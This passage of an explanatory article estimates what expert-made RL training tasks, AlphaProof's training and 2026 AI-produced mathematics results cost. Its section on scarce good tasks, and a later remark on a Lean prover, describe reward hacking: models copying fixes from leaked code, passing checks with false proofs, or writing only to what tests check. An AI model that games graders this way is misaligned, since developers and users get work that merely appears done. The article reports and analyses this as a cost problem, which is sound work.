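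Those rates are high. On 4 December 2026, AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* listed median advertised rates for law, medicine and finance that ranged from $24 an hour on one platform to $300 on another. The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026) reports that Mercor, a large supplier of expert contractors, pays 30,000 of them a total of more than $4 million a day. That is about $133 per person per day, so most of them probably work only a few hours a day. The total would come to about $1.5 billion over a year.

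Developers' total spending is harder to establish because estimates cover different things. The Information reported in September 2025, according to Barber and Denain, that Anthropic had considered a budget of more than $1 billion for RL environments over the next year. Wing VC's *RL Environments for Agentic AI*, an investor's undated analysis, estimates that Anthropic spends tens of millions of dollars a year with suppliers of coding and computer-use environments and projects three- to fivefold growth into 2026. Even fivefold growth would leave that spending well below $1 billion. Both figures could be right if the plan included a lot of in-house work or if Anthropic didn't carry it out in full.

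A broader category, "human data", also includes people's worked solutions and their ratings of a model's answers. *本周AI项目推荐｜智能知识、Copula Lab、UniPat…谁在给中国模型造后训练数据与考场？* (黄, 2026) cites an estimate from Handshake, which sells such data, that several leading AI companies each spend nearly $1 billion a year on it. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026), citing Forbes, reports that China's six largest AI developers spend about $500 million a year with American data-labelling firms. It gives no separate figure for environments.

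All of these sums are small compared with spending on compute. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts Anthropic's bill for compute and infrastructure at almost $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026. A budget of $1 billion a year for environments would be about 2.5% of that spending, annualized. The comparison is a bit unfair to Mechanize, because its argument was only about the compute used in RL, and much of the $10 billion went on serving customers. If a quarter of the spending went on RL, environments would cost a tenth as much as RL compute, the ratio Greenblatt expected.

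### Whether Mechanize's forecast came true

In August 2025 Erdil and colleagues predicted that within about a year developers would prefer quality to quantity and spend a few thousand dollars per task on their flagship models. The published prices for ordinary training tasks don't support this. Only the top of Barber and Denain's price range reaches the bottom of the forecast. Their interviews took place well before the forecast year ended, but the Chinese prices from November 2026 are no higher, and complete work records cost about $1,400.

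Mechanize's own staff now describe the market differently too. In the 2026 discussion, Stephen Yang, an engineer at the company, says developers buy cheaper training tasks in bulk because RL learns so slowly from each example that they need a great many. They pay more for each task in an evaluation, or "eval", which researchers use to compare versions of a model.

Erdil's explanation is that a developer may run the same trusted eval on hundreds of internal versions, repeating each task dozens of times to reduce noise. Each eval task therefore uses a lot of compute in total, which makes a good one worth paying for. The 2025 forecast made the same argument about training tasks. It seems to have been right that heavily used tasks are worth paying for, but wrong about how heavily developers would use each training task.

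The forecast was more accurate about who would make the tasks. Erdil and colleagues expected suppliers to move from casual contractors to full-time experts, and a second Huxiu article, *大模型数据的隐秘江湖* (2026), reports that Handshake AI now employs about 800 experts full-time. But far more people still do this work casually, including Mercor's 30,000 contractors.

At the January price range, the 6.6 million tasks in the combined example would cost $1.3 billion to $13 billion. The compute for one run would cost roughly $1 billion to $3 billion. No developer is known to have spent close to $13 billion on tasks. Either developers reuse tasks in their RL runs more than Mechanize assumed, or they depend on large numbers of very cheap tasks, or they still use far less than 6,000 years of task-time.

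### Why good tasks are scarce

More money would not immediately produce 6.6 million good tasks. A researcher at a smaller AI laboratory told Barber and Denain of contracts worth $300,000 to $500,000. At $1,000 per task, each would buy 300 to 500 tasks, so 6.6 million tasks would require more than 13,000 such contracts. One founder said that experts are fairly easy to find, but that the hard part is managing them and checking their work.

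The main thing to check for is reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing the work. For example, a coding environment may accidentally include later versions of the software, from which the model can copy the repair. RL reinforces whatever scores well, so if the grader has a gap, the developer pays to train a model that looks for such gaps. Closing these gaps takes many rounds of testing. CMLKevin and Sun (2026), in *RL Reward-Hack Auditing for Chinese AI Safety*, report that two thirds of the RL environments the Chinese company Xiaomi published with its MiMo v2.6 model leaked information through their logs of code changes. They are planning an auditing service for such faults, and say that Chinese developers assign too few people to the problem.

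A grader can also reject correct work. Software tests written by a project's own programmers often check for details that the instructions never mention, such as a hidden label on a text box. According to Niederman and colleagues, a model trained on many tasks like this learns to guess what the tests will check and to neglect everything else. One result is a pop-up window that passes its tests but closes and loses the user's text if the user drags the mouse outside it while selecting a line.

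Even well-known collections have these problems. According to 虎嗅网, OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified after a check found substantial faults in 59.4% of the 138 tasks examined. People had already reviewed the benchmark to remove unfair tasks. A supplier delivering thousands of tasks a month at a few hundred dollars each is unlikely to do better without spending much more on review.

Outside programming, somebody usually has to create the standard of success first. *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, explains that no test can establish whether a financial analysis or an advertisement is good, so AI companies have paid professionals billions of dollars in total to write detailed criteria. The article follows one of Mercor's contractors, who had lost her writing work to ChatGPT. On her first project, several hundred people were writing sample questions, ideal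 answers and lists of criteria, at several hours per task. The project stopped two days after she joined. Nobody told the contractors which company the work was for or how it would use the results, and without that information people can't easily judge which criteria will matter to the model's eventual users.

Some suppliers cheat as well. 虎嗅网 describes a 5-million-yuan order that passed through so many subcontractors that the final workers received 1.5 to 3 yuan per item. They labelled the first 5% carefully and padded out the rest. Buyers have responded by training models with and without a supplier's data to see whether it helps, and blacklisting suppliers whose data doesn't. None of the per-task prices include the compute used for these tests.

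### Making tasks with less human work

Mechanize proposed solving the shortage with replication training, in which a model receives a detailed specification of an existing program and has to write one that behaves identically. The original program supplies the right answers, so nobody has to write them, and there is a vast amount of software to copy. Barnett and colleagues suggested starting with small command-line tools and moving up to websites, professional software and games.

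They acknowledged that good tests would still take a lot of engineering and that programmers rarely have to copy a program exactly. They also doubted that replication would be enough to automate all work. A model that can build complex software from a precise specification may still be poor at management or at planning in areas other than software.

Mechanize later built an eval of this kind, GBA Eval, which gives a model 24 hours to write an emulator for Nintendo's Game Boy Advance. The console always responds the same way to the same inputs, and the model can compare its emulator with a perfect one. According to Niederman and colleagues, most models tested only whether games would start. Models such as Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, which newer ones have since overtaken, sometimes got past the start menu in their tests, but none played a game. Their emulators usually started games correctly and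 then failed during play. A grader would miss these failures too unless somebody thought of the inputs that expose them, so a reference program removes only part of the cost.

Automated systems already make programming tasks in large numbers. Kourabi and Patel describe SWE-rebench, which began with 450,000 proposed code changes from public projects. A language model wrote installation instructions for each candidate. The system then ran the project's tests and kept the task only if at least one test failed before the change and every test that had failed passed after it. After filtering, 21,336 tasks remained, or about 5%. A second system, SWE-smith, has a model put bugs into working code and keeps the bugs that make a test fail.

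DeepSeek used 24,667 coding tasks from public repositories to train its V3.2 model. That is a large collection by current standards, but the combined example would need about 270 times as many tasks, and they would have to be much longer than most bug fixes. Kourabi and Patel believe that companies now want fresh code so much that they buy failed start-ups for their private repositories.

AI builds some of its own training tasks, mainly where existing software tests can confirm that a task works. A few companies also have models write grading criteria for other kinds of work, although Kourabi and Patel found in January 2026 that developers still relied mostly on criteria written by people. Some AI-written text probably also gets into material that people are supposed to have written. One person Barber and Denain interviewed worried about how to ensure that contractors were not just using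 language models.

In 2025 Greenblatt thought it would be about three years before models could build high-quality environments mostly by themselves. He guessed that a new kind of environment takes an engineer a few days, so a model would need to complete 24-hour tasks at least 80% of the time. Models have improved quickly at long software tasks since then and may reach that level sooner than he expected. He didn't expect a sharp threshold, because models would be helping people build environments long before they could do it alone.

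If models took over most of this work, the price per task could fall a long way, and estimates based on what experts charge in 2026 would be too high. The price would probably fall most in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the finished task. In a profession whose standards exist mostly in its members' judgement, a developer would still have to pay some members to say what good work is.

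## What it took to train AI for advanced mathematics

Some mathematical AI systems already learn mostly from machine-generated tasks, with a machine grading every attempt. Google DeepMind trained AlphaProof this way, and its published figures make it the best-documented case from a leading laboratory. OpenAI instead trained general reasoning models on many kinds of task. Its models have since proved much harder theorems, but OpenAI has published very little about the compute and data used to train them.

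### Training with a proof checker

A Lean proof is a series of steps called tactics. Each tactic changes the list of goals, the statements that still need proof. Induction, for example, replaces one goal with two. The proof is finished when no goals remain. Kripner and Straka (2026), in *NanoProof*, rebuilt this kind of system on a small scale, following AlphaProof's design closely. Training repeats four steps:

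1. The training program picks a theorem. It gives less weight to theorems the model has never proved and to those it now proves every time.
2. The model suggests several tactics for the current goal. Lean runs them, and the program discards any that are invalid.
3. The search continues from the most promising results. To judge which those are, the model estimates how many steps each branch still needs.
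4. If the search finds a proof, its steps become new training data. Shorter proofs earn a higher reward.

This takes a large supply of theorems, and people have written relatively few in Lean. Google DeepMind therefore fine-tuned Gemini, its general language model, to translate problems from ordinary mathematical prose into Lean. Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) describes a collection of about one million problems. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), a press release for the scientific paper on AlphaProof, reports 80 million translated statements. If they all came from the same million problems, each problem yielded an average of about 80 statements.

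Many of these translations could be wrong without doing much harm, because a mistranslated problem is usually still a definite statement that AlphaProof can try to prove or disprove. The essay *AlphaProof and the IMO* explains that the developers "just needed a lot of problems stated in Lean".

Kripner and Straka also list AlphaProof's reported compute in TPU-days, each a day's use of one Google AI chip. They assume a version of the chip with nearly the same peak speed as Nvidia's H100, so the table uses the H100's price of $2 an hour.

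| Stage | TPU-days | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Base training of the proving model | 10 | $480 |
| Translating problems into Lean | 100,000 | $4.8 million |
| RL | 80,000 | $3.8 million |
| Extra training for one hard problem | 500 | $24,000 |

The first three stages cost about $8.6 million. They would have used 1.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP if the chips had run at peak speed, which is about 1% of the estimate for the largest training runs of 2026. The actual amount was lower.

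Translation averaged about 6 cents for each of the 80 million statements, and RL added another 5 cents. Training tasks usually cost at least $200 each, so the same number of them would have cost $16 billion even at the lowest usual price. This comparison slightly overstates mathematics' cost advantage, because a $200 task may involve hours of work in a simulated office. But every Lean problem uses the same environment and grader, so a new training task needs only a new statement.

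The last row of the table is harder to classify because it covers training that a user would have to repeat for each hard problem. When AlphaProof could not solve a problem, it generated variations and kept training on the ones it could prove until it solved the original. *Formal Conjectures* (2026) reports that an attempt without this extra training took about 0.8 TPU-hours at the larger of two search settings. The 500 TPU-days of extra training are 15,000 times as much. For a test set of 244 problems, the extra training would take 122,000 TPU-days, more than all of the original RL.

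AlphaProof is best known for solving three of the six problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a competition for high-school students. A separate geometry system solved a fourth. Their combined score was equivalent to a silver medal, although some solutions took up to three days.

### The human work behind AlphaProof

Lean has a large shared library, Mathlib, of definitions and proved results that new proofs can use. Kripner and Straka count more than 124,000 definitions and 255,000 proofs in it. Google DeepMind also trained AlphaProof on Mathlib, and acknowledges that the system would not have been possible without contributors to Lean and Mathlib.

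Developers can use the library for free, so its cost doesn't appear in any training budget. If each proof took its author two hours, which is only a guess, the proofs would represent 510,000 hours of work, or about 255 working years. At a mathematician's average annual pay of $129,260, that work would cost $33 million, nearly four times the $8.6 million for AlphaProof's compute. To automate an occupation without such a library, developers would have to pay for one or find a substitute.

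People also wrote the original million problems, and Google DeepMind credits nine Lean experts with advising on and contributing to the project. People translated the competition problems into Lean by hand. A faulty translation matters much more in the competition than in training, because a correct proof of the wrong statement earns no points. Two prominent mathematicians, Timothy Gowers and Joseph Myers, then scored the solutions.

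Even checking the proofs needed human attention. Kripner and Straka's prover worked through an interface that at first did not pass every step to Lean's kernel, the core program that decides whether a proof is valid. The prover found 12 false proofs that the interface accepted. The same kind of reward hacking affects software tasks, but here it was much easier to fix because Kripner and Straka could run every finished proof through Lean itself.

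Lean doesn't check whether a formal statement expresses what a mathematician meant. In *h1*, Moalla, Rammal and colleagues (2026) ran general language models on a collection of formalised conjectures and found several that the models could disprove in a few lines because someone had formalised them incorrectly. One was the Poincaré conjecture, a proven theorem whose Lean version lacked a hypothesis. Such a mistake matters little in one of 80 million exercises, but if the statement is supposed to be a famous open problem, someone who understands the problem has to read it.

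AI now does much of the other work of putting mathematics into Lean. According to *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026), the start-up Math, Inc. used its system Gauss to write about 200,000 lines of Lean verifying proofs about the densest way to pack spheres in eight and 24 dimensions. For eight dimensions, Gauss had a blueprint, a detailed plan that people had already prepared, although Scientific American describes that part as the work of a system that needed no human intervention. For 24 dimensions, it worked from the original research paper. If systems like this keep improving, later models will depend less on people to extend the library, though they will still benefit from the part people wrote first.

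### What open models publish

Kripner and Straka's comparison shows that developers who release a model's weights often still withhold its training data and compute figures. The comparison table includes the closed model AlphaProof as a reference point.

| Model | Starting point | Mathematical training data | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| NanoProof (2026) | New model, 1 billion parameters | 10 billion tokens of mathematical text; 258,000 proof steps from Mathlib; 97,000 machine-translated problems | 3.2 × 10²⁰ |
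| BFS-Prover (2025) | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Not released | At least 7.6 × 10²³, for pretraining the starting model |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2 (2025) | Model with 671 billion parameters | Not released | Not released; Kripner and Straka estimate 10²⁵ |
| AlphaProof (closed) | New model, 3 billion parameters | 80 million machine-translated statements, plus Mathlib | 1.4 × 10²⁵, without extra training on single problems |

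The estimate for DeepSeek-Prover-V2 is little more than a guess from the model's size and training method. Only NanoProof has a complete public record of its data, code and compute. Its training took about 245 chip-hours, or around $490 at $2 an hour. It solved 50.8% of the test problems in MiniF2F, a benchmark of olympiad and undergraduate mathematics, with 16 attempts at each. HyperTree Proof Search, a similar system from 2022, scored lower with about 90 times as much compute.

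NanoProof was cheap partly because Kripner and Straka downloaded problems that other people had already translated. The $490 figure excludes the cost of making that dataset, which nobody has disclosed. For AlphaProof, translation used more than half of the initial compute.

NanoProof is also much weaker than the other models. BFS-Prover solved 73% of the same test problems, and Goedel-Prover-V2, another open model from 2025, solved 88% with 32 attempts at each. Both started from large pretrained models, so counting only the fine-tuning would understate the compute they required. Kripner and Straka calculate that pretraining BFS-Prover's starting model alone took about 1,000 times as much compute as the whole NanoProof project.

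### Training a general model instead

In 2025 an experimental OpenAI model solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), enough for a gold medal. It wrote its proofs in ordinary language, without Lean or other tools. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer*, OpenAI said it had not trained the model specifically for Olympiad problems. OpenAI researcher Alexander Wei, quoted in *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal*, attributed the result to advances in "general-purpose reinforcement learning" and extra compute while the model was working.

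This avoids translating anything into Lean but gives up Lean's automatic grading. A numerical answer is easy to compare with a reference, while a proof several pages long may contain a subtle mistake in any line. Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math* describes the team's decision to work on RL for such hard-to-verify tasks rather than use formal verification. For the final evaluation, three former IMO medallists graded each proof independently. OpenAI has not explained how it scored proofs during training. Noam Brown, another member of the team, confirmed that it had used new general-purpose techniques but gave no technical details, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims a breakthrough in LLM reasoning on complex math problems*.

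In *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025), the Chinese developer DeepSeek trained a language model to find faults in written proofs, then used its judgements to help train the model that writes them. A further check tested whether the faults the grading model reported were real. As the proofs became harder to judge, DeepSeek spent more compute on checking each one and used the results to improve the grader, without human labels. The resulting system reached gold-medal level on the 2025 IMO problems. A proof that passes is still less certain than one checked by Lean, because the grader is a model that can make mistakes.

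Human grading becomes expensive when most attempts fail. Google DeepMind ran a model on a large set of problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. *LeanMarathon* (2026) reports that of 200 candidate solutions that graders marked as correct or incorrect, only 6.5% were "meaningfully correct", or about one useful proof for every 15 gradings. At that ratio, RL would require far more grading than human experts could handle, because a model makes millions of attempts.

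By 2026 general models had also become very good at writing Lean. Moalla and colleagues gave them a simple program that returns Lean's error messages, lets them search Mathlib, and keeps them working until they find a proof or run out of budget. On FATE-X, a set of 100 algebra problems at or above the level of a doctoral qualifying exam, the general model DeepSeek V4 Flash solved 43 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol solved 90. Leanstral 1.5, a model trained for Lean, had solved 34.

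DeepSeek V4 Flash solved 64 of 100 formalised research conjectures that mathematicians had already settled, and AlphaProof solved 50. AlphaProof was at some disadvantage because it ran without its extra training on single problems. But *Eureka* (2026) reports a similar result for a slightly newer DeepSeek model, which had no task-specific training and proved 670 of the 672 problems in PutnamBench, a collection from an undergraduate competition. In Moalla and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.5 also proved 670, which they describe as all the solvable problems in the set.

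"No task-specific training" means only that the people who built the proving service added none. DeepSeek may well have included Lean in the model's earlier training, and general models have very likely learned from Mathlib because it is public. Some of the work has also moved from training into the software around the model. Moalla and colleagues found large differences between simple programs of this kind, depending on how efficiently the model could edit a proof and get a response from Lean.

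The evidence therefore favours general training as the better way to build a strong mathematical model, but doesn't show that it is cheaper. DeepSeek V4 Flash outperformed a specialist, but its training also developed abilities unrelated to mathematics. AlphaProof, which could do only one thing, cost millions of dollars to train.

### What the laboratories withhold

OpenAI has disclosed more about its 2026 results than about the models behind them. In September, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) settled the problem by proving that smooth fluid motion can break down in finite time. It includes a version of the proof in Lean. OpenAI released many more results in October. Its *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* gives the number of problems attempted and the average compute for each result, but no figures for training compute or data.

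OpenAI began training the model on 28 August, according to its *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*. Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, quotes OpenAI as saying that its agents found the proof on 5 September, 88 hours after the first of them started. The model was therefore good enough to try the problem after about four days of training. Pretraining one of the largest models of 2026 probably took months, so OpenAI most likely further trained an existing model. If so, nearly all the compute behind the proof went into a model that OpenAI would have built anyway. But OpenAI has not said how many chips it used or whether the new training concentrated on mathematics.

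Outsiders also don't know how many mathematical problems the model practised on, what share of its RL those problems made up, how much OpenAI paid experts to write or grade them, or how many failed experiments came first. Another possible input is the work of the model's users. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, had spent almost a year on related problems with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, and they had put all their drafts into Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. Buckmaster asked OpenAI whether it had trained the model on those sessions or given the model access to them. By his account, as Willison quotes it, OpenAI told him that the model did not look up user data, but did not answer when he asked again about training. This doesn't establish that the drafts were in the training data, but an estimate based on purchased data could miss something valuable, since a year of two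 experts' unfinished research would be hard to buy.

Without these figures, nobody outside a laboratory can calculate what it costs to "train a mathematician". The published figure for AlphaProof, $8.6 million, leaves out Gemini's training, Mathlib and the staff, and general models have since overtaken the system. A large 2026 training run, estimated at 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, would cost about $1.8 billion at $2 per chip-hour and 40% of peak speed, but that would cover everything the model can do. The second figure is about 200 times the first, and neither is the cost of the mathematical ability that the leading models now have.

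### How much of the cost belongs to mathematics

Even if OpenAI published all of its figures, someone would still have to decide how much of the compute and data to attribute to mathematics. Accountants have the same problem with joint costs, such as those of a railway line that carries both passengers and freight. Several answers are defensible, and they can differ greatly.

One way to estimate the cost of training AI for mathematics is to count the share of the training budget spent on it. If mathematical problems took up a hypothetical 5% of a $1.8 billion run, their share would be $90 million. The true percentage may be hard to define even for the developer, because a page from a physics textbook teaches some mathematics, and a Lean proof is also a computer program.

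Another option is to charge mathematics only the avoidable cost, which is what the developer would save by leaving it out. This matches how developers decide, because they want a general model for programming and office work anyway. But if practice at proofs also makes a model better at programming, removing that practice would harm the model's most profitable use, and mathematics should be charged less than the full $90 million. Nobody has shown how large this effect is in the 2026 models.

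A third measure is the compute and data needed to build a system for mathematics alone. AlphaProof comes closest to such a system, but even its developers needed Gemini to translate the problems. A modern equivalent might need most of a general model's pretraining, because research mathematics requires reading papers, understanding loosely worded problems and writing explanations. In that case, a system for mathematics alone would take nearly as much compute and data as the general model, and so would a system for many other occupations.

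An estimate that starts from today's general models should use the avoidable cost and report the shared training separately. A developer could measure the avoidable cost by training the same model twice, with and without the mathematical data, and comparing the results on mathematics and other work. Nobody is likely to do this at full scale, because each run would cost $1.8 billion, but an experiment with smaller models could show whether training on mathematics also improves other work, which would offset part of its cost.

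## What AI-produced mathematics costs, and how much of a mathematician's job it covers

Once a developer has trained a model, each further theorem requires only the compute and human work used to produce it. The compute costs OpenAI has published for some of its 2026 results range from about $200 per problem to several million dollars, but none of these figures covers all the work behind a result.

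| Month in 2026 | Result | Published details of the effort |
|---|---|---|
| May | Disproof of the unit-distance conjecture | No cost |
| August | Ten results in mathematics and theoretical computer science | About $2,000 of tokens |
| September | Solution of the Navier–Stokes problem | About 10,000 agents and 130 billion output tokens; several million dollars |
| October | 722 manuscripts on 372 problems | About 4,000 problems tried |
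| November | Proof of the Riemann hypothesis | No cost; a mathematician guided the model |

### Ten proofs for $2,000

In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart when n points lie in a plane. Most mathematicians came to believe this number grows only slightly faster than n. In May an OpenAI model found arrangements with at least n^(1+δ) such pairs for some fixed δ > 0, and Will Sawin of Princeton then showed that δ can be 0.014. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* describes the method as a straightforward query to a chatbot. OpenAI had run the model on a collection of Erdős's problems, but its announcement doesn't give the collection's size or the cost.

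OpenAI did give a price for its next batch. *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* puts the cost of "the total number of tokens needed to find solutions to these problems" at roughly $2,000. In a post with the same title, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) reported that OpenAI had spent less than $2,000 on each problem. OpenAI's reference to a "total" for "these problems" suggests that the figure covers all ten, which would average $200 each, or about three hours of a mathematician's pay. If Willison's reading is right, the ten cost less than $20,000 altogether.

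The $2,000 is a notional price for the search for proofs. An internal version of OpenAI's Astra model found them, but the company priced the tokens at the public rate for GPT-5.6 Sol, an older model. The price doesn't cover the next steps, in which people used Astra to prepare the manuscripts and the model translated each argument into Lean.

It probably doesn't include the failed attempts either. OpenAI's Noam Brown said the company had tried other major problems without success, though it hadn't spent a lot on each (quoted by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*). Willison noted that OpenAI didn't disclose how many.

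Knowing which problems a model can solve is very valuable. After the announcement, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic gave the ten problems to Fable, one of the company's Claude models. It solved five within a day, using a generic prompt and no internet access. But Alpöge already knew that an AI could solve all ten, so he spent nothing on problems an AI had no hope of solving. Finding out what the same results would have cost with Fable from the start would require running it on every problem OpenAI tried.

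### Counting the failed attempts

October's release is more useful here, because the number of attempts is public. According to Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026), the company gave an unreleased model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt. The resulting manuscripts contain solutions or progress on 372 of them, a success rate p of 9.3%. The general formula is

> compute per success = cost of a successful attempt + cost of a failed attempt × (1 − p) ÷ p

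If failures and successes cost the same, the total cost per success is 1 ÷ 0.093, or about eleven, times the cost of one attempt. Failures may well cost more, because a model that finds a proof can stop, while one that doesn't may continue until its budget runs out. If a failed attempt costs twice as much as a successful one, the total is about 20 times the cost of a successful attempt. Counting only full solutions would raise the multiple further. If half of the 372 were partial progress, it would be about 21 even with equal costs.

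If each attempt cost $200, the average from August, the compute for each success would cost about $2,150. Someone also has to check the results. The Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) reports that about 45% of the manuscripts came with proofs that a computer can check, which leaves about 400 for people to read. If an expert needed 20 hours for each, the reading would take about 7,900 hours, or four working years. At a mathematician's average pay, that would add about $1,300 to the cost of each of the 372 problems. The 20 hours is a guess, but even at 10 hours, checking would be a large part of the cost.

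AI-produced mathematics needs checking. OpenAI withdrew three of its 722 manuscripts the day after releasing them because of a sign error, as Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). In February, OpenAI had also attempted First Proof, a set of ten research-level questions that mathematicians had chosen to test AI. It first believed that its answer to the second question was probably correct, but changed its mind after experts commented on it.

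A success rate also depends on the list of problems and on what counts as a success. In 2025 Terence Tao and three colleagues tried AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that searches for better constructions by rewriting programs, on 67 problems. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* reports that AlphaEvolve improved on the best known result for 23 of them. But the improvements were small, and the four mathematicians spent a day or two on each problem. Tao described the field's record at that point as "scattered successes among a big sea of unreported failures".

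The factor of eleven is an average, so it can't be used to predict the price of the next theorem. The problems left unsolved in October are probably harder on average, and a second run with the same model and budget would solve a smaller share. A better model can reverse this quickly. In August a research version of Claude tried to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The hypothesis is true if all the important zeros of a certain function lie on one line. Mathematicians had proved this for at least 41.6% of the zeros, and Anthropic says Claude raised the figure to 67.2% but got no further. Three months later Claude and Alpöge had the full proof. The total cost should include the August attempt, but its failure was a poor predictor of what the next attempt could do.

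### Several million dollars for Navier–Stokes

Since 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute has offered $1 million for a solution to each of its Millennium Prize Problems. In September OpenAI ran a new model on all six that were still open, along with some easier questions. OpenAI reports that the model's agents wrote about 300 billion tokens, including 130 billion on the proof that smooth fluid motion can break down.

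Willison priced the 300 billion tokens at $15 million, using the public rate for GPT-6 Astra of about $50 per million output tokens. The same rate gives $6.5 million for Navier–Stokes alone. In Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026), Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI estimates the computational cost at several million dollars. The two methods agree reasonably well, given that the public rate includes a markup and is for a weaker model, and that Willison did not price the text the agents read.

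The proof therefore cost about 30,000 times as much as one of the ten August proofs. For $6.5 million, a university could employ 50 mathematicians for a year at average pay, though it is unclear whether they would have solved the problem. Mowshowitz argues that mathematicians already work hard on proofs and usually need years to get into a new area, so extra money would produce few results quickly.

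Including the other problems multiplies the cost by only 2.3, compared with eleven in October. OpenAI's staff kept the increase down by redirecting agents after almost 100 of them had spent about 50 hours solving a related question about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction. They moved agents over from the other Millennium problems, gave them the Euler proof and encouraged different groups to try different approaches. They also used Codex to collect each group's best ideas and pass them on. A few researchers' pay for five days is tiny compared with $6.5 million, but without their decisions the agents might have used far more compute or found nothing.

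Earlier research contributed even more. According to Quanta, OpenAI's agents and the rival team of Alpöge and Buckmaster both relied heavily on a method by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. The two Spanish mathematicians combined infinitely many well-behaved solutions so that the result broke down. By 2023 their method worked for a version of the Euler equations, but only with an irregular outside force. The AI systems made it work with a smooth force, which the prize problem requires.

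Martínez-Zoroa had begun this work in a 2021 dissertation, when most specialists preferred computer-assisted methods. OpenAI paid nothing for any of it. The company says that anonymised data from Buckmaster and Alpöge's use of its products probably didn't help improve its models, but that it can't rule this out.

Formalising the proof took another 17 hours with GPT-6 Astra. Training is the largest omitted cost. Spreading a $1.8 billion training run over October's 372 problems would add $4.8 million to each, though only part of that cost should be attributed to mathematics.

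### What Alpöge contributed to the Riemann proof

Alpöge announced the proof of the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November. Grey Enlightenment points out in *You couldn’t have proved the Riemann hypothesis on a $200/month Claude/GPT plan* (2026) that Alpöge has not said how much compute it took. But he has described who did what, in a note that Mowshowitz quotes at length in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

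By this account, Alpöge chose the direction. He set out to combine two ideas that had already worked together in a simplified setting, and he found the right counterpart to that setting in the real problem. From there, he writes, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line." He says Claude produced tens of surprising steps. One involved theta lifts, which turn one highly symmetric function into another and which the argument uses repeatedly. Claude suggested that, for a sum over the prime powers up to X, the chain of lifts should be √X long, an idea Alpöge expected would make other mathematicians "fall out of their chairs".

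His timeline runs from 6 October, when OpenAI announced a related result, to 16 November, when he and Claude had proved a more general form of the hypothesis. A mathematician on average pay earns about $14,500 in those six weeks, but that is a poor measure of the value of his guidance, because very few people could have given it. He is also describing his own work with his employer's product. Nobody has published a test of whether the same model could have found the proof from a generic prompt, or how much more compute that would have taken.

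OpenAI's May result and most of October's needed no such guidance from an expert. But the role Alpöge describes for himself is closer to a supervisor suggesting a promising approach to a talented student than to someone checking a machine's output. The cost of compute doesn't include this part of a mathematician's job.

### When a proof counts as finished

The Riemann proof was 17 million lines of Lean. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the statement and the proof the next day, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). By 25 November there was a 76,000-line version, which Michael Rubinstein checked by computer and described in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). At one minute per line, a person would need about 140 working years to read the original and about seven and a half months to read the shorter version. Alpöge had predicted that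 people would simplify the proof massively, "likely immediately", and within a week they had, at least in length.

TechSpot's *Math's biggest open problem may have fallen to AI* (2026) called the original proof unreadable to humans. In its *AHM Statement on the Announced Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Association for Human Mathematics accused AI companies of valuing technical validity over accountability, clarity and understanding. It said that no human could reasonably claim to understand the proof or take responsibility for it, and that no mathematician could be fully certain it was correct. Certification by computer has largely answered the last point, but it doesn't explain why the theorem is true.

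The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), published on 4 December, calls the Navier–Stokes announcement a moment of "enormous historic significance" and accepts that the proof has passed formal verification. But it says the principles behind the prize concern both correctness and "the broad acceptance that flows from understanding". The institute expects a rigorous human understanding to be hard to reach, and has neither awarded nor refused the prize. OpenAI does not intend to claim it.

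The cost estimate depends on what counts as the product. A true statement with a guarantee was finished when Lean accepted the proof, but a theorem that mathematicians understand and can use needs further work, which nobody has priced. Anthropic says that understanding a new result well enough to be confident in it can take months or even years. Formalisation saves the part of that time spent checking for errors.

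A case from 2026 shows that work can remain after a proof has been verified. Alpöge and Buckmaster had a Lean-verified proof for the Euler equations by 22 August. Buckmaster called the first AI-written proof he received "the most horrendous I have ever read", and the two planned a more elegant version. They had not finished it 16 days later, when news of OpenAI's work led them to publish. Buckmaster apologised that one of their three papers was "AI slop".

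The other case is one of August's ten results, about games in which two players share quantum particles. It shows that the players' chance of winning many copies of a game at once falls exponentially with the number of copies. Henry Yuen had proved a weaker version in 2016, and the AI's proof starts from his paper. In comments that Mowshowitz reproduces, Yuen guessed that he might check the calculations in an afternoon but would still not know why anyone would have thought to try that approach. OpenAI had published the model's narration of its reasoning, which Yuen found interesting but opaque.

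### The rest of the job

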